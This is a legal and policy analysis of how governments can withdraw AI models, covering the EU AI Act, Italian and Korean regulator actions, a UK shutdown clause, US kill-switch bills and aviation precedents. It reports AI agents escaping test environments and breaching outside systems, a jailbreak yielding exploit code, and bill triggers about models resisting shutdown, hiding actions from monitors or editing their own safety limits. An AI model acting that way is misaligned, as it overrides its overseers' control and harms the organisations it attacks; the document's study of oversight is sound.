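The EU's AI Act of 2024 distinguishes a model, such as Claude Fable 5, from an AI system, which is a product built on a model, such as a chatbot app or a tool for sorting job applications. National authorities supervise most systems, but only the European Commission, through its AI Office, enforces the rules for general-purpose models (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). Developers of the most capable models must also evaluate them and reduce any "systemic risks", which include cyber offence and loss of control (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*).

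Developers have had these duties since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act covers anyone who offers a model in the EU, wherever they are based, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The Commission would normally begin by asking for documents. *Article 91* of the Act requires it to give the legal basis and purpose of its request and set a deadline. *Article 92* lets the AI Office test the model itself if the answers are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which fills in the procedure, lets the office demand access to the weights and the servers. The office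 can also make the developer turn off logging so that the developer cannot watch the tests.

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may then request a developer to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". In EU product law, a withdrawal stops further supply and a recall covers products that people already have. A company that hosts its own model can do both by switching it off. Like an American order, an EU request could not retrieve copies of published weights.

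Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a company that fails to comply with an Article 93 request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The request is therefore a withdrawal order in the strict sense, though a company that refuses it risks only a fine, not the criminal penalties that Commerce Secretary Lutnick threatened.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", while a withdrawal need only be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the article would let the Commission skip the evaluation and go straight to withdrawal, the most drastic measure. EU judges would probably still require good evidence, because EU law requires officials to choose the least burdensome measure that will work.

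The AI Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first. If the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the developer's commitments binding and close the matter. The EU's procedural rules list reasons for reopening a case that was heading towards a fine, including broken commitments, misleading information and a significant change in the risk. Anthropic's deal with the Commerce Department in June was similar, but Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing his licence requirement.

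### What the company is entitled to

Article 94 gives model developers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, with the necessary changes (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*). Article 18 requires officials to state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it. They must also give the company at least 10 working days to respond before they act. If the matter is too urgent for that, they must hear from the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure.

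This is close to what the US Supreme Court required for the suspended racehorse trainer in *Barry v. Barchi*. In Europe, though, a developer can rely on a written rule and does not have to persuade a judge to balance its interests against the government's.

A company has more procedural rights when it faces a fine. The Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The company can see the documents mentioned in the findings with secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually see them in full, but the Commission's internal papers stay closed. These rights apply to proceedings for a fine, so a developer that obeys a withdrawal request may never get them. The same problem exists under American export law.

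A company can also go to court. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, which reproduces part of the Act's preamble, confirms that the EU's Court of Justice can review every Commission decision under the Act. The judges can replace a fine with their own figure, which may be higher. A company might have to show that a "request" counts as a decision, but this should not be difficult because the Commission can fine it for refusing.

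Suing does not suspend the measure, so the company would have to ask the court for a suspension and show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. As in the United States, lost revenue is rarely enough unless it threatens the company's survival. Unlike the APA, EU law allows a claim for damages if officials committed a sufficiently serious breach, though companies seldom win these claims.

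### Acting urgently

The procedural regulation came into force on 10 August 2026. Article 5(3) lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens a case for a fine. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also find "prima facie", meaning on a first look at the evidence, that the developer has broken the Act.

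Suppose researchers found a simple jailbreak in a powerful model, as Amazon's researchers did in June. Unlike Lutnick, who did not have to accuse Anthropic of breaking any rule, the Commission would have to identify a duty that the developer had probably breached, most likely the duty to reduce systemic risks. Showing that the model was dangerous would not be enough. The developer could reply that it had tested its safeguards thoroughly, and that a company can do everything the Act requires and still miss one prompt.

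Article 5(3) does not mention a hearing, though a developer could rely on Article 94 for a prompt one afterwards. Neither provision sets a time limit on the measure. By contrast, the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, requires interim measures to last for a specified period, though the Commission can renew them.

A developer might also challenge the interim power itself. The Digital Services Act provides for interim measures in the statute, but for AI models the Commission wrote the power into its own regulation, under clauses of the AI Act that let it set "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards". A developer could argue that an emergency ban is neither. The Commission would answer that Article 93 already lets it withdraw a model and Article 94 allows for urgent cases, so the regulation only explains how to use an existing power. This argument seems stronger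 for a measure that respects Article 94 than for an indefinite ban with no hearing.

### Products built on a model

Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, a national authority that suspects an AI system is a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must first evaluate it. If the system breaks the AI Act, the authority must tell the company to correct, withdraw or recall it by a deadline of at most 15 working days. If the company does not do enough, the authority can take the system off its national market and must notify the Commission and the other member states. The Commission and those states then have three months to object, or 30 days if the system does something the Act bans outright. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified, and the other member states must also take appropriate restrictive measures.

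These national powers have limited relevance to the big developers. Amendments to the Act in July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus, gave the AI Office sole supervision of systems built on the provider's own model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). These include ChatGPT and Claude. The AI Office has all the powers of a national authority over the systems it supervises, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The national authority would usually remain responsible for a medical start-up's product built on OpenAI's model.

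Centralising the work avoids 27 different decisions about one chatbot. Some national authorities may also not be ready to do it. Marcelin found that in March 2026, seven months after the deadline for naming national contact points, the Commission's list covered only eight of the 27 member states.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first test concerns two accidents that happened while AI companies were testing their models. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Commission officials were in talks with both companies by 31 July.

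OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office thought them insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The scientific panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents on 9 October. In December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

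Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to these incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before the company puts it on the market. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The lawyers' argument is strongest for a model that nobody outside the company could use yet. If the company was already selling the model in Europe, the testing did not come "before" its release. The exclusion also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach the real world. But the Act's drafters were thinking of planned real-world trials, and a company that tried to seal off its test can fairly say that it was not running one.

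The exemption matters more for fines than for withdrawals, because a model has to be on the market before anyone can withdraw it. If an accident in testing showed that a model already on sale was dangerous, the Commission could use that evidence to ask for the model's withdrawal without penalizing the company for the test.

Political pressure may restrain the Commission more than the exemption does. The Next Web reported that President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law. Ordering the withdrawal of a leading American model would be far more provocative than a fine.

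### Italy and ChatGPT

The best-known European withdrawal came more than a year before the AI Act. On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. A chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they type, so the order amounted to a shutdown there. OpenAI blocked Italian users within about a day.

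The Garante based the order on Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets authorities limit or ban the processing of personal data. Its president signed the order alone under an urgency rule, subject to confirmation by the full board, and did not hear from OpenAI first. But the Garante published the order with its reasons, which were that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it, produced false statements about real people, and did not check users' ages. The Garante also mentioned a recent leak of users' conversations and payment details, and explained how to appeal the order to a court.

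OpenAI's managers met the Garante by video within a week. On 11 April the Garante published its conditions. By the end of the month OpenAI had to post a proper privacy notice, change its legal basis for training, ask users their age, and let people object to the use of their data or have errors corrected. It had until the end of September to introduce a stronger age check. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, after about four weeks.

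ChatGPT was offline for longer than Claude Fable 5, but after twelve days both OpenAI and the public knew exactly what the company had to do. OpenAI could also comply narrowly, because it needed to know only its users' approximate location, not their nationality.

The legal dispute lasted much longer than the shutdown. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for similar failings and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed, and a court in Rome annulled it in March 2026. The ruling came nearly three years after ChatGPT returned, which would be much too late to help a company that needs its model back.

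### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

The Garante acted even faster against the Chinese developer DeepSeek. On 28 January 2025 it asked the two companies behind the chatbot what personal data they collected and whether they stored it in China, and gave them 20 days to answer. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante called this answer completely unsatisfactory and, again under the GDPR, ordered them to stop processing Italians' data immediately.

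Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek had a chance to respond before the order, but the Garante published no list of conditions for DeepSeek's return. DeepSeek had denied the regulator's authority, which made negotiation difficult, so the obvious way back was to accept that the GDPR applied and answer the Garante's questions. The order did not affect DeepSeek's published weights, which Italians could run without sending the company any data.

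DeepSeek cooperated more with South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission, which wrote to the company on 31 January 2025. By mid-February, DeepSeek had appointed a local representative and admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean privacy law. The commission recommended that DeepSeek suspend new downloads of its app while it fixed the problems. DeepSeek agreed, and new downloads stopped on 15 February.

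DeepSeek accepted a recommendation, so this was not strictly a withdrawal order. It was also narrower than the Italian measures. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open, though the regulator advised users not to enter personal information. Because the concern was privacy, users could protect themselves to some extent. A similar measure would do little about a jailbreak used for hacking, because an attacker who already had the app would keep using it.

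The regulator announced the suspension and its reasons on 17 February and published its findings on 24 April. DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data, including what they typed into the chatbot, to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent. The regulator recommended that DeepSeek delete the transferred prompts and publish a privacy policy in Korean. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after about ten weeks.

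Privacy regulators have an easier job than security officials in some ways. They can usually publish their evidence, since a missing privacy notice isn't secret, and a company can fix many of the faults with new notices and settings. But even in a security case, Lutnick could have published conditions for Fable's return, as the Garante did for ChatGPT.

### A British emergency switch

In May 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour member of the UK Parliament, proposed a power to shut down data centres, or AI systems running in them, during an emergency. He drafted it as new clause 12 of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and eleven other MPs from several parties backed it. Sobel told the Commons that "there is no big red button to shut down a data centre" that endangers the public (Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026).

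Under the UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, a minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a security or operational failure in important computer networks, and that the failure posed a "catastrophic risk", such as large-scale disruption of essential services. Sobel said the power would also cover cases with enough evidence that things "will go wrong", but his clause requires the failure to have already happened. A newly discovered jailbreak would not meet that test until somebody had used it.

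The minister would have to give Parliament a report with reasons within seven days and try to arrange a debate. The High Court could cancel or change the government's requirements and order compensation, which would make the clause more generous than American law. But operators would have the right to written reasons and to apply to the High Court only when officials step in to enforce the rules, for instance by closing a building because they think an operator is breaking them. An operator that obeyed the original shutdown direction would not clearly have this right and would have to rely on ordinary judicial review, in which judges rarely award compensation.

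The government had not endorsed Sobel's clause when A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* described it. The Commons debated the clause alongside other proposals on 16 June, four days after Lutnick's letter (Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones later proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. His proposal suggests that the Commons had not added the clause to the bill.

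### The procedures side by side

| Measure | Published reasons | Hearing first | Time limit | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | None from the government at the time; the leaked letter named a risk but gave no facts | Phone calls, whose content is disputed | None | Within the department; narrow claims in court |
| EU request under Article 93 | Company must get exact grounds; no clear duty to publish them | At least 10 working days, except in urgent cases | None | EU courts |
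| Italy, ChatGPT, 2023 | Yes | No | None at first; conditions after 12 days | Italian courts |
| Italy, DeepSeek, 2025 | Yes | Written questions only | None | Italian courts |
| South Korea, DeepSeek, 2025 | Yes | Yes, in talks | Until DeepSeek made improvements | Little to appeal, since DeepSeek agreed |
| UK clause 12 (proposed) | Report to Parliament within seven days | No | None | High Court for enforcement steps; otherwise judicial review |

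None of these measures had a fixed end date, so Lutnick's "until further notice" was not unusual. His letter differed more in its lack of published facts and conditions. No court restored any of the services in time to make a difference. OpenAI in Italy, DeepSeek in South Korea and Anthropic in the United States got their products back by satisfying the officials who had objected, which is much easier when the officials have put their demands in writing.

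## What procedure would make a withdrawal order fair and open to challenge?

A fair procedure would let officials act within hours, then require them to prove their case to an independent reviewer within days. Neither of the two most detailed proposals before American lawmakers does both. The AI Kill Switch Act sets short deadlines but leaves the first review to the department that issued the order. The FRONTIER Act has fuller safeguards, but an order might not reach a judge for about six weeks. Aviation law, which also deals with sudden danger and expensive shutdowns, has a better procedure than either.

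### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, soon after an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face. In *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), Lieu's office also cited the June order against Anthropic, for which the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law".

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give the Secretary of Homeland Security the power to order a withdrawal, acting through the director of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. It covers companies that offer an AI system to others through an API or hosted service, if the computing power used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million and the company earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The bill doesn't cover developers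 that only publish weights, which makes sense because they have no hosted service to shut down.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. The bill calls this a "deployment-corrections framework", the idea O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2023.

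The Secretary could issue an emergency order after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that one of these incidents had occurred:

- The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
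- It hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting unauthorised access to its own weights.

Incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" don't count. Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults.

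The bill requires the order to be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company would have to preserve the weights and the records of what the model did, tell users how the order affects them, and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary would have to report to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require the Secretary to give the company reasons for the order. It also sets no expiry date for the order or conditions for lifting it.

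The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. The bill does not mention a stay, but it leaves the APA in place, so the court could probably grant one. The court could also set the order aside as arbitrary, which it cannot do with an export control letter.

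A company that disobeyed an order would face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing, compared with up to $2 million a day for other violations. There are no criminal penalties, so a large developer might risk ignoring an order for a few days while it went to court, though the Attorney General could ask a judge to enforce the order.

### The other proposals

The FRONTIER Act sets out a far more detailed procedure. Jay Obernolte's office announced it on the same day as the Kill Switch Act (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Under the July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Lori Trahan, 2026) defines this as a present or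 impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as a model escaping control or giving someone help with a cyber weapon that is not otherwise publicly available.

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, which lapses after at most 45 days. Before issuing it, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why the danger is too close to allow this. A final order requires a written finding with the facts behind it. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a new finding. Every order must state what would get it lifted.

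Anthropic has been campaigning for a narrower power. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting the government block a model in limited circumstances, based on third-party assessments. In October Politico obtained a draft bill that the company said was based on the policy framework it had promoted since June. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company said it would revise the draft after safety advocates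 objected.

On 18 November, California's government recommended that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) combines this power with mandatory standards, independent testing at every stage, and shutdown plans that companies would have to prepare and verify in advance. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

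A day later, two Democrats and a Republican in the House published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Sara Jacobs's office, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promised "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger, along with due process for developers. A discussion draft followed within two weeks. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, rate it above its rivals because government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models against federal standards. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately after the law passed, but most other measures would take 18 months to come into effect. During that time, the government might have the power to stop a model but no standards for deciding when to do so.

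Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have not made clear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off, or when that would be justified. This is a fair criticism of California's summary, which names no trigger and no form of appeal. It applies less to H.R. 9917, which names the official and lists the available measures, though its trigger is vague. The FRONTIER Act specifies all three in detail. All the federal bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them first, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

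### Recalls and emergency orders in aviation

The Consumer Product Safety Commission can order a company to recall a product that presents a "substantial product hazard", but its staff must first prove this at a formal hearing. This process can take years. A case against Amazon over carbon monoxide alarms and other goods sold on its site lasted from July 2021 to January 2025. If a product poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the Commission can go straight to a federal judge, who can order the product off the market. A judge can also halt sales for up to 30 days at a time while a recall hearing continues.

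Companies usually agree to a recall long before any of this, partly because they fear bad publicity. In April 2021 the Commission publicly warned people with small children to stop using a Peloton treadmill after a child died. Peloton called the warning misleading but agreed to a recall 18 days later. A public warning would work less well against a jailbreak, because it would tell attackers which model to try.

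The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is a closer model because it can act before any hearing. It may suspend the certificate of a pilot, an airline or a repair station immediately if it finds that safety requires it. The holder has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency, to review whether there is an emergency. The NTSB must answer within five days. If it finds no emergency, the suspension stops while the appeal continues. The NTSB must decide the whole appeal within 60 days, and the FAA has the burden of proof.

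H.R. 9917 has the same 48-hour and five-day deadlines, but the Secretary would review their own order, and a missed deadline would count against the company.

The FAA uses a different power to ground a whole type of aircraft. In March 2019 it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes that killed 346 people. The statute requires only that the FAA believe there is an emergency and begin a proceeding immediately. A company has 60 days to challenge the order in a federal appeals court. The grounding lasted 20 months, until Boeing had changed the software. Grounding a whole type of aircraft is the aviation measure that most resembles withdrawing a popular AI model, and the quick independent review does not cover it.

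### The June order under these rules

The Kill Switch Act would probably not have authorised the order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable had not resisted a shutdown, hidden anything from its monitors or killed anyone. The government could best argue that Fable pursued an unintended goal by writing exploit code that Anthropic had tried to prevent, but Amazon's researchers had asked for the code and had got around the safeguards themselves. Their work was also very likely "structured testing", which the bill excludes. Suspicions about Chinese access to Mythos 5 would not have counted either, because they concerned customers and not the model's conduct.

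Anthropic might not have been a covered company. Coverage under the bill depends on how much a company earned from "such technology" in the previous calendar year, and Fable had been on sale for three days. Officials would reply that the phrase covers all of a company's large AI systems. That is the more sensible reading, but Congress should clarify the wording.

Lieu's office claimed that the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents", but it would have done little about the problem in June and would not have stopped Commerce from using export law instead. The FRONTIER Act would come closer, because it would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Even then, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could have argued that he was acting on a different risk, that foreign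 military intelligence would get the models.

The letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. The table compares what happened with the position under each procedure, assuming the trigger had been met and the order had arrived at that same time.

| | What happened | H.R. 9917 | FRONTIER Act, July text | Review like the NTSB's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 2, 14 June | Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington | Last chance to ask for reconsideration; models offline | Anthropic could apply for a hearing, until day 10 | Last chance to ask an independent board for review |
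| Day 7, 19 June | Models offline, no known deadline | Secretary decides, or silence counts as refusal | No decision due yet | Board decides whether there is an emergency; if not, models return |
| Day 18, 30 June | Commerce lifted the requirement | At best, a ruling on a stay from the D.C. Circuit | Models could still be offline, with a hearing pending and no court review | If the board found an emergency, a full decision due within weeks |

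Asking for reconsideration under H.R. 9917 could delay a company's court challenge. Courts generally do not treat an order as final for a company that has asked the agency to reconsider it, so Anthropic might have had to wait until day 7 to go to the D.C. Circuit. It would then have had 11 days to get a stay. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, the same court refused a stay in April and did not rule on the case until late September.

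Under the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic could have seen all the information Lutnick relied on, and he would have had to justify the order at a hearing. But he would have had 30 days from Anthropic's application to hold the hearing and decide. Until he issued a final order, a court could have reviewed the provisional one only on a claim that the law or his authority under it was unconstitutional. A claim that this order punished Anthropic for its speech might have had to wait for the final order.

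### The trigger and the evidence

H.R. 9917's trigger is too narrow because officials would have to wait for an incident even if tests had shown that a model would help anyone make a nerve agent. It is also too broad, since three of the four kinds of incident require no harm. A coding agent hiding a failed test from its monitoring software would arguably count as an incident, and only the proportionality requirement would then protect the company from a shutdown.

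A better trigger would be that a fault is likely to cause serious harm before the developer could fix it. The FRONTIER Act is fairly close to this, but some safety advocates think a high threshold is dangerous. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft could make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market than it is today. His concern is reasonable, because officials can seldom show in advance that a flaw will injure 50 people rather than 20. Lawmakers could keep the high threshold for a full shutdown and set a lower one for smaller steps, such as blocking one technique.

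The standard of evidence could also rise over time. On the first day, it might be enough for government engineers to have reproduced the fault. After a week, officials should have to persuade an independent reviewer that the fault is serious and that other models do not offer attackers the same help. Even when intelligence agencies cannot prove what an enemy is planning, they can usually prove what a model does, which is the part of the case a developer is best placed to answer.

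### Who decides, and who checks the technical case

A single Cabinet secretary could decide quickly, and Congress would know whom to blame for a mistake. The Secretary of Homeland Security oversees CISA, which has expertise in cyberattacks, while the Secretary of Commerce oversees CAISI, the centre that tests AI models. But a single politician may be too cautious about a risk or may hold a grudge against the company. A commission with members from both parties would be harder to misuse, though it might take days to agree. Congress could combine the two approaches by letting the secretary issue the order and requiring a separate body to confirm it within a week.

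California's proposal would give a second government the same power. The FRONTIER Act makes its procedure exclusive only for federal officials, and Hashim and colleagues note that none of the latest federal bills would override stronger state laws. A developer could therefore satisfy the federal government and still have to keep its model offline because of a California order. Supporters of the state power would reply that it is meant to let California act if the federal government does nothing.

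Someone also has to examine the model. The FRONTIER Act would leave this to licensed private organisations, which would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary if they found an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft has the same deadline and lets AI companies pay their evaluators, provided the payment doesn't depend on the results. An evaluator who hopes to be hired again may still hesitate to report a good customer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five leading developers.

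Government testers also have a conflict of interest if they work for the secretary whose order is under review. The people who report a danger should therefore not check that finding on appeal. A standing panel of outside engineers with security clearances could check it instead. Recruiting experts with no ties to any AI company would be difficult, but the panel would need only a few people for a few days at a time.

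### Treating similar models alike

Lutnick's letter named two models from one company, although Anthropic later found that several other models could produce the same exploit. Neither H.R. 9917 nor the FRONTIER Act would require officials to test a rival's model before ordering a withdrawal. Requiring this test would protect a company from political targeting. The results would also show whether the order could achieve anything, since attackers can switch to another model in minutes.

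Comparing models takes time, though, and the government should not have to leave a dangerous model online while it tests others. It could act first and publish the comparison within a week or two. If other models had the same fault, officials would have to restrict them as well, explain why they were treating them differently, or lift the order. Different treatment might be legitimate, for instance if one company had already started to block the technique.

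Equal treatment also depends on public rules. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, points out that the administration has not published the framework it now uses for new models, so it is unclear which models the framework covers. A developer cannot show that officials treated it worse than a competitor if nobody outside the government knows what the competitor had to do.

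### How much to switch off, and for how long

An order should go no further than the danger requires. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary restrict a model for particular people, uses or means of access, and H.R. 9917 requires proportionate action. Neither bill makes officials explain why a milder step would fail, but they should have to. They should also have to ask the provider whether it can carry out a narrow order, since Anthropic could not in June.

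Officials may fear that attackers will get past any partial measure, for example by finding a new prompt an hour after one is blocked. That is a good reason to allow a shutdown when a partial measure has failed or very probably would. Even then, the developer needs access to the model to test a fix. Similarly, when the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, it still allowed test flights without passengers.

The order should also have an end date. The usual objection is that a danger does not disappear on a fixed day, and a developer might wait for the order to lapse. The FRONTIER Act deals with this by letting the Secretary renew a final order on current facts. It also bars a second provisional order for the same conduct unless the facts are materially different. But 45 days, two and a half times the length of the June shutdown, is too long for a first order. Renewal can also become routine, as it has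 with the emergency rules for railways, so an independent reviewer should have to approve each renewal.

### Reasons without instructions for attackers

Publishing the reasons for an order lets customers, Congress and rival developers judge whether it was justified, but it could also help attackers. If Lutnick had written on 12 June that Fable would expose software flaws when someone asked it to "fix this code", he would have given attackers the method.

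Security researchers usually tell a company about a flaw privately and publish the details after it has had time to fix it. Officials could likewise give the company the full test immediately and publish only the kind of harm, how serious it is, and what the company must do to get the order lifted. They could publish the technique once the company had blocked it. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary remove sensitive passages from a published order but requires an explanation of what is missing and why.

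That Act has a large gap, because it requires publication only of final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order. A provisional order like the one in June could begin and end without the public ever seeing its reasons, though Congress would get a copy within three days.

### A quick appeal

The best reform to H.R. 9917 would keep its deadlines and move the first appeal to an independent board, as in aviation. If the board found no emergency, the order would be suspended automatically. If the board missed its deadline, the order should lapse, because otherwise the government would benefit from the delay.

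Five days may be too short for a board to judge a complicated danger, and a mistake could let an attack happen. The NTSB can often decide from a short file whether a pilot is an immediate danger, but experts may disagree for weeks about a new AI model. The board could choose something between a full shutdown and a full return, such as restoring the model for known business customers first or keeping it offline for another week while engineers finished a specific test. The government could also ask a court for an urgent stay if it thought the board had made a dangerous mistake.

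A deadline for the courts to rule would help too. The FRONTIER Act requires a trial judge to set a schedule within 10 days of a lawsuit, but not to decide anything by then. Congress could require a ruling on a temporary stay within a week or so and allow more time for the rest of the case.

### Keeping users supplied

A sudden shutdown can harm people who have nothing to do with the danger. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reported that H.R. 9917 raised concerns about continuity for business customers. The bill requires the company to notify users, but only after the order arrives. The Secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but the section on emergency orders does not repeat this requirement.

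Moving hospitals and power companies to an older model is usually safer than letting them keep a withdrawn one for a few weeks, though an exemption would be simpler. Attackers could steal an exempt customer's login, and a fault in the model itself might put a hospital's own systems at risk. In June, for example, Anthropic could still offer the older Claude Opus 4.8. A replacement may behave differently, so important customers would need to test it before an emergency. Keeping a replacement ready could be a condition of selling to them.

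### Could someone misuse the switch?

The harshest critics of H.R. 9917 think its shutdown mechanism is itself a security hole. CyberScoop's opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* compares the mechanism to a chip that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls while giving the government a way to listen in. Researchers found a serious flaw in the chip a year later. The article warns that banks, power grids and water systems will come to depend on AI agents, and that an attacker who took control of the switch could disable them all.

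The comparison is weaker than it looks because the Clipper Chip guaranteed the government access, whereas under H.R. 9917 the company would operate the switch. Companies that host their own models can also already turn them off, as Anthropic did within hours in June, without any law requiring a special mechanism. Still, a hacker, a dishonest employee or someone with a forged government order might trigger a shutdown. H.R. 9917 doesn't require companies to verify each order through a separate channel or to have two senior employees approve a full shutdown. Congress could reduce the risk by adding both requirements.

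The article also argues that foreign governments will not want to rely on American AI agents if Washington can have them switched off. Those governments are worried about lawful use of the switch, which better security would not prevent. The June letter had already shown them that Washington could order a shutdown without the bill. A law with a narrow trigger, published conditions and an independent appeal might reassure them somewhat, but only if officials could no longer bypass it with an export control letter.
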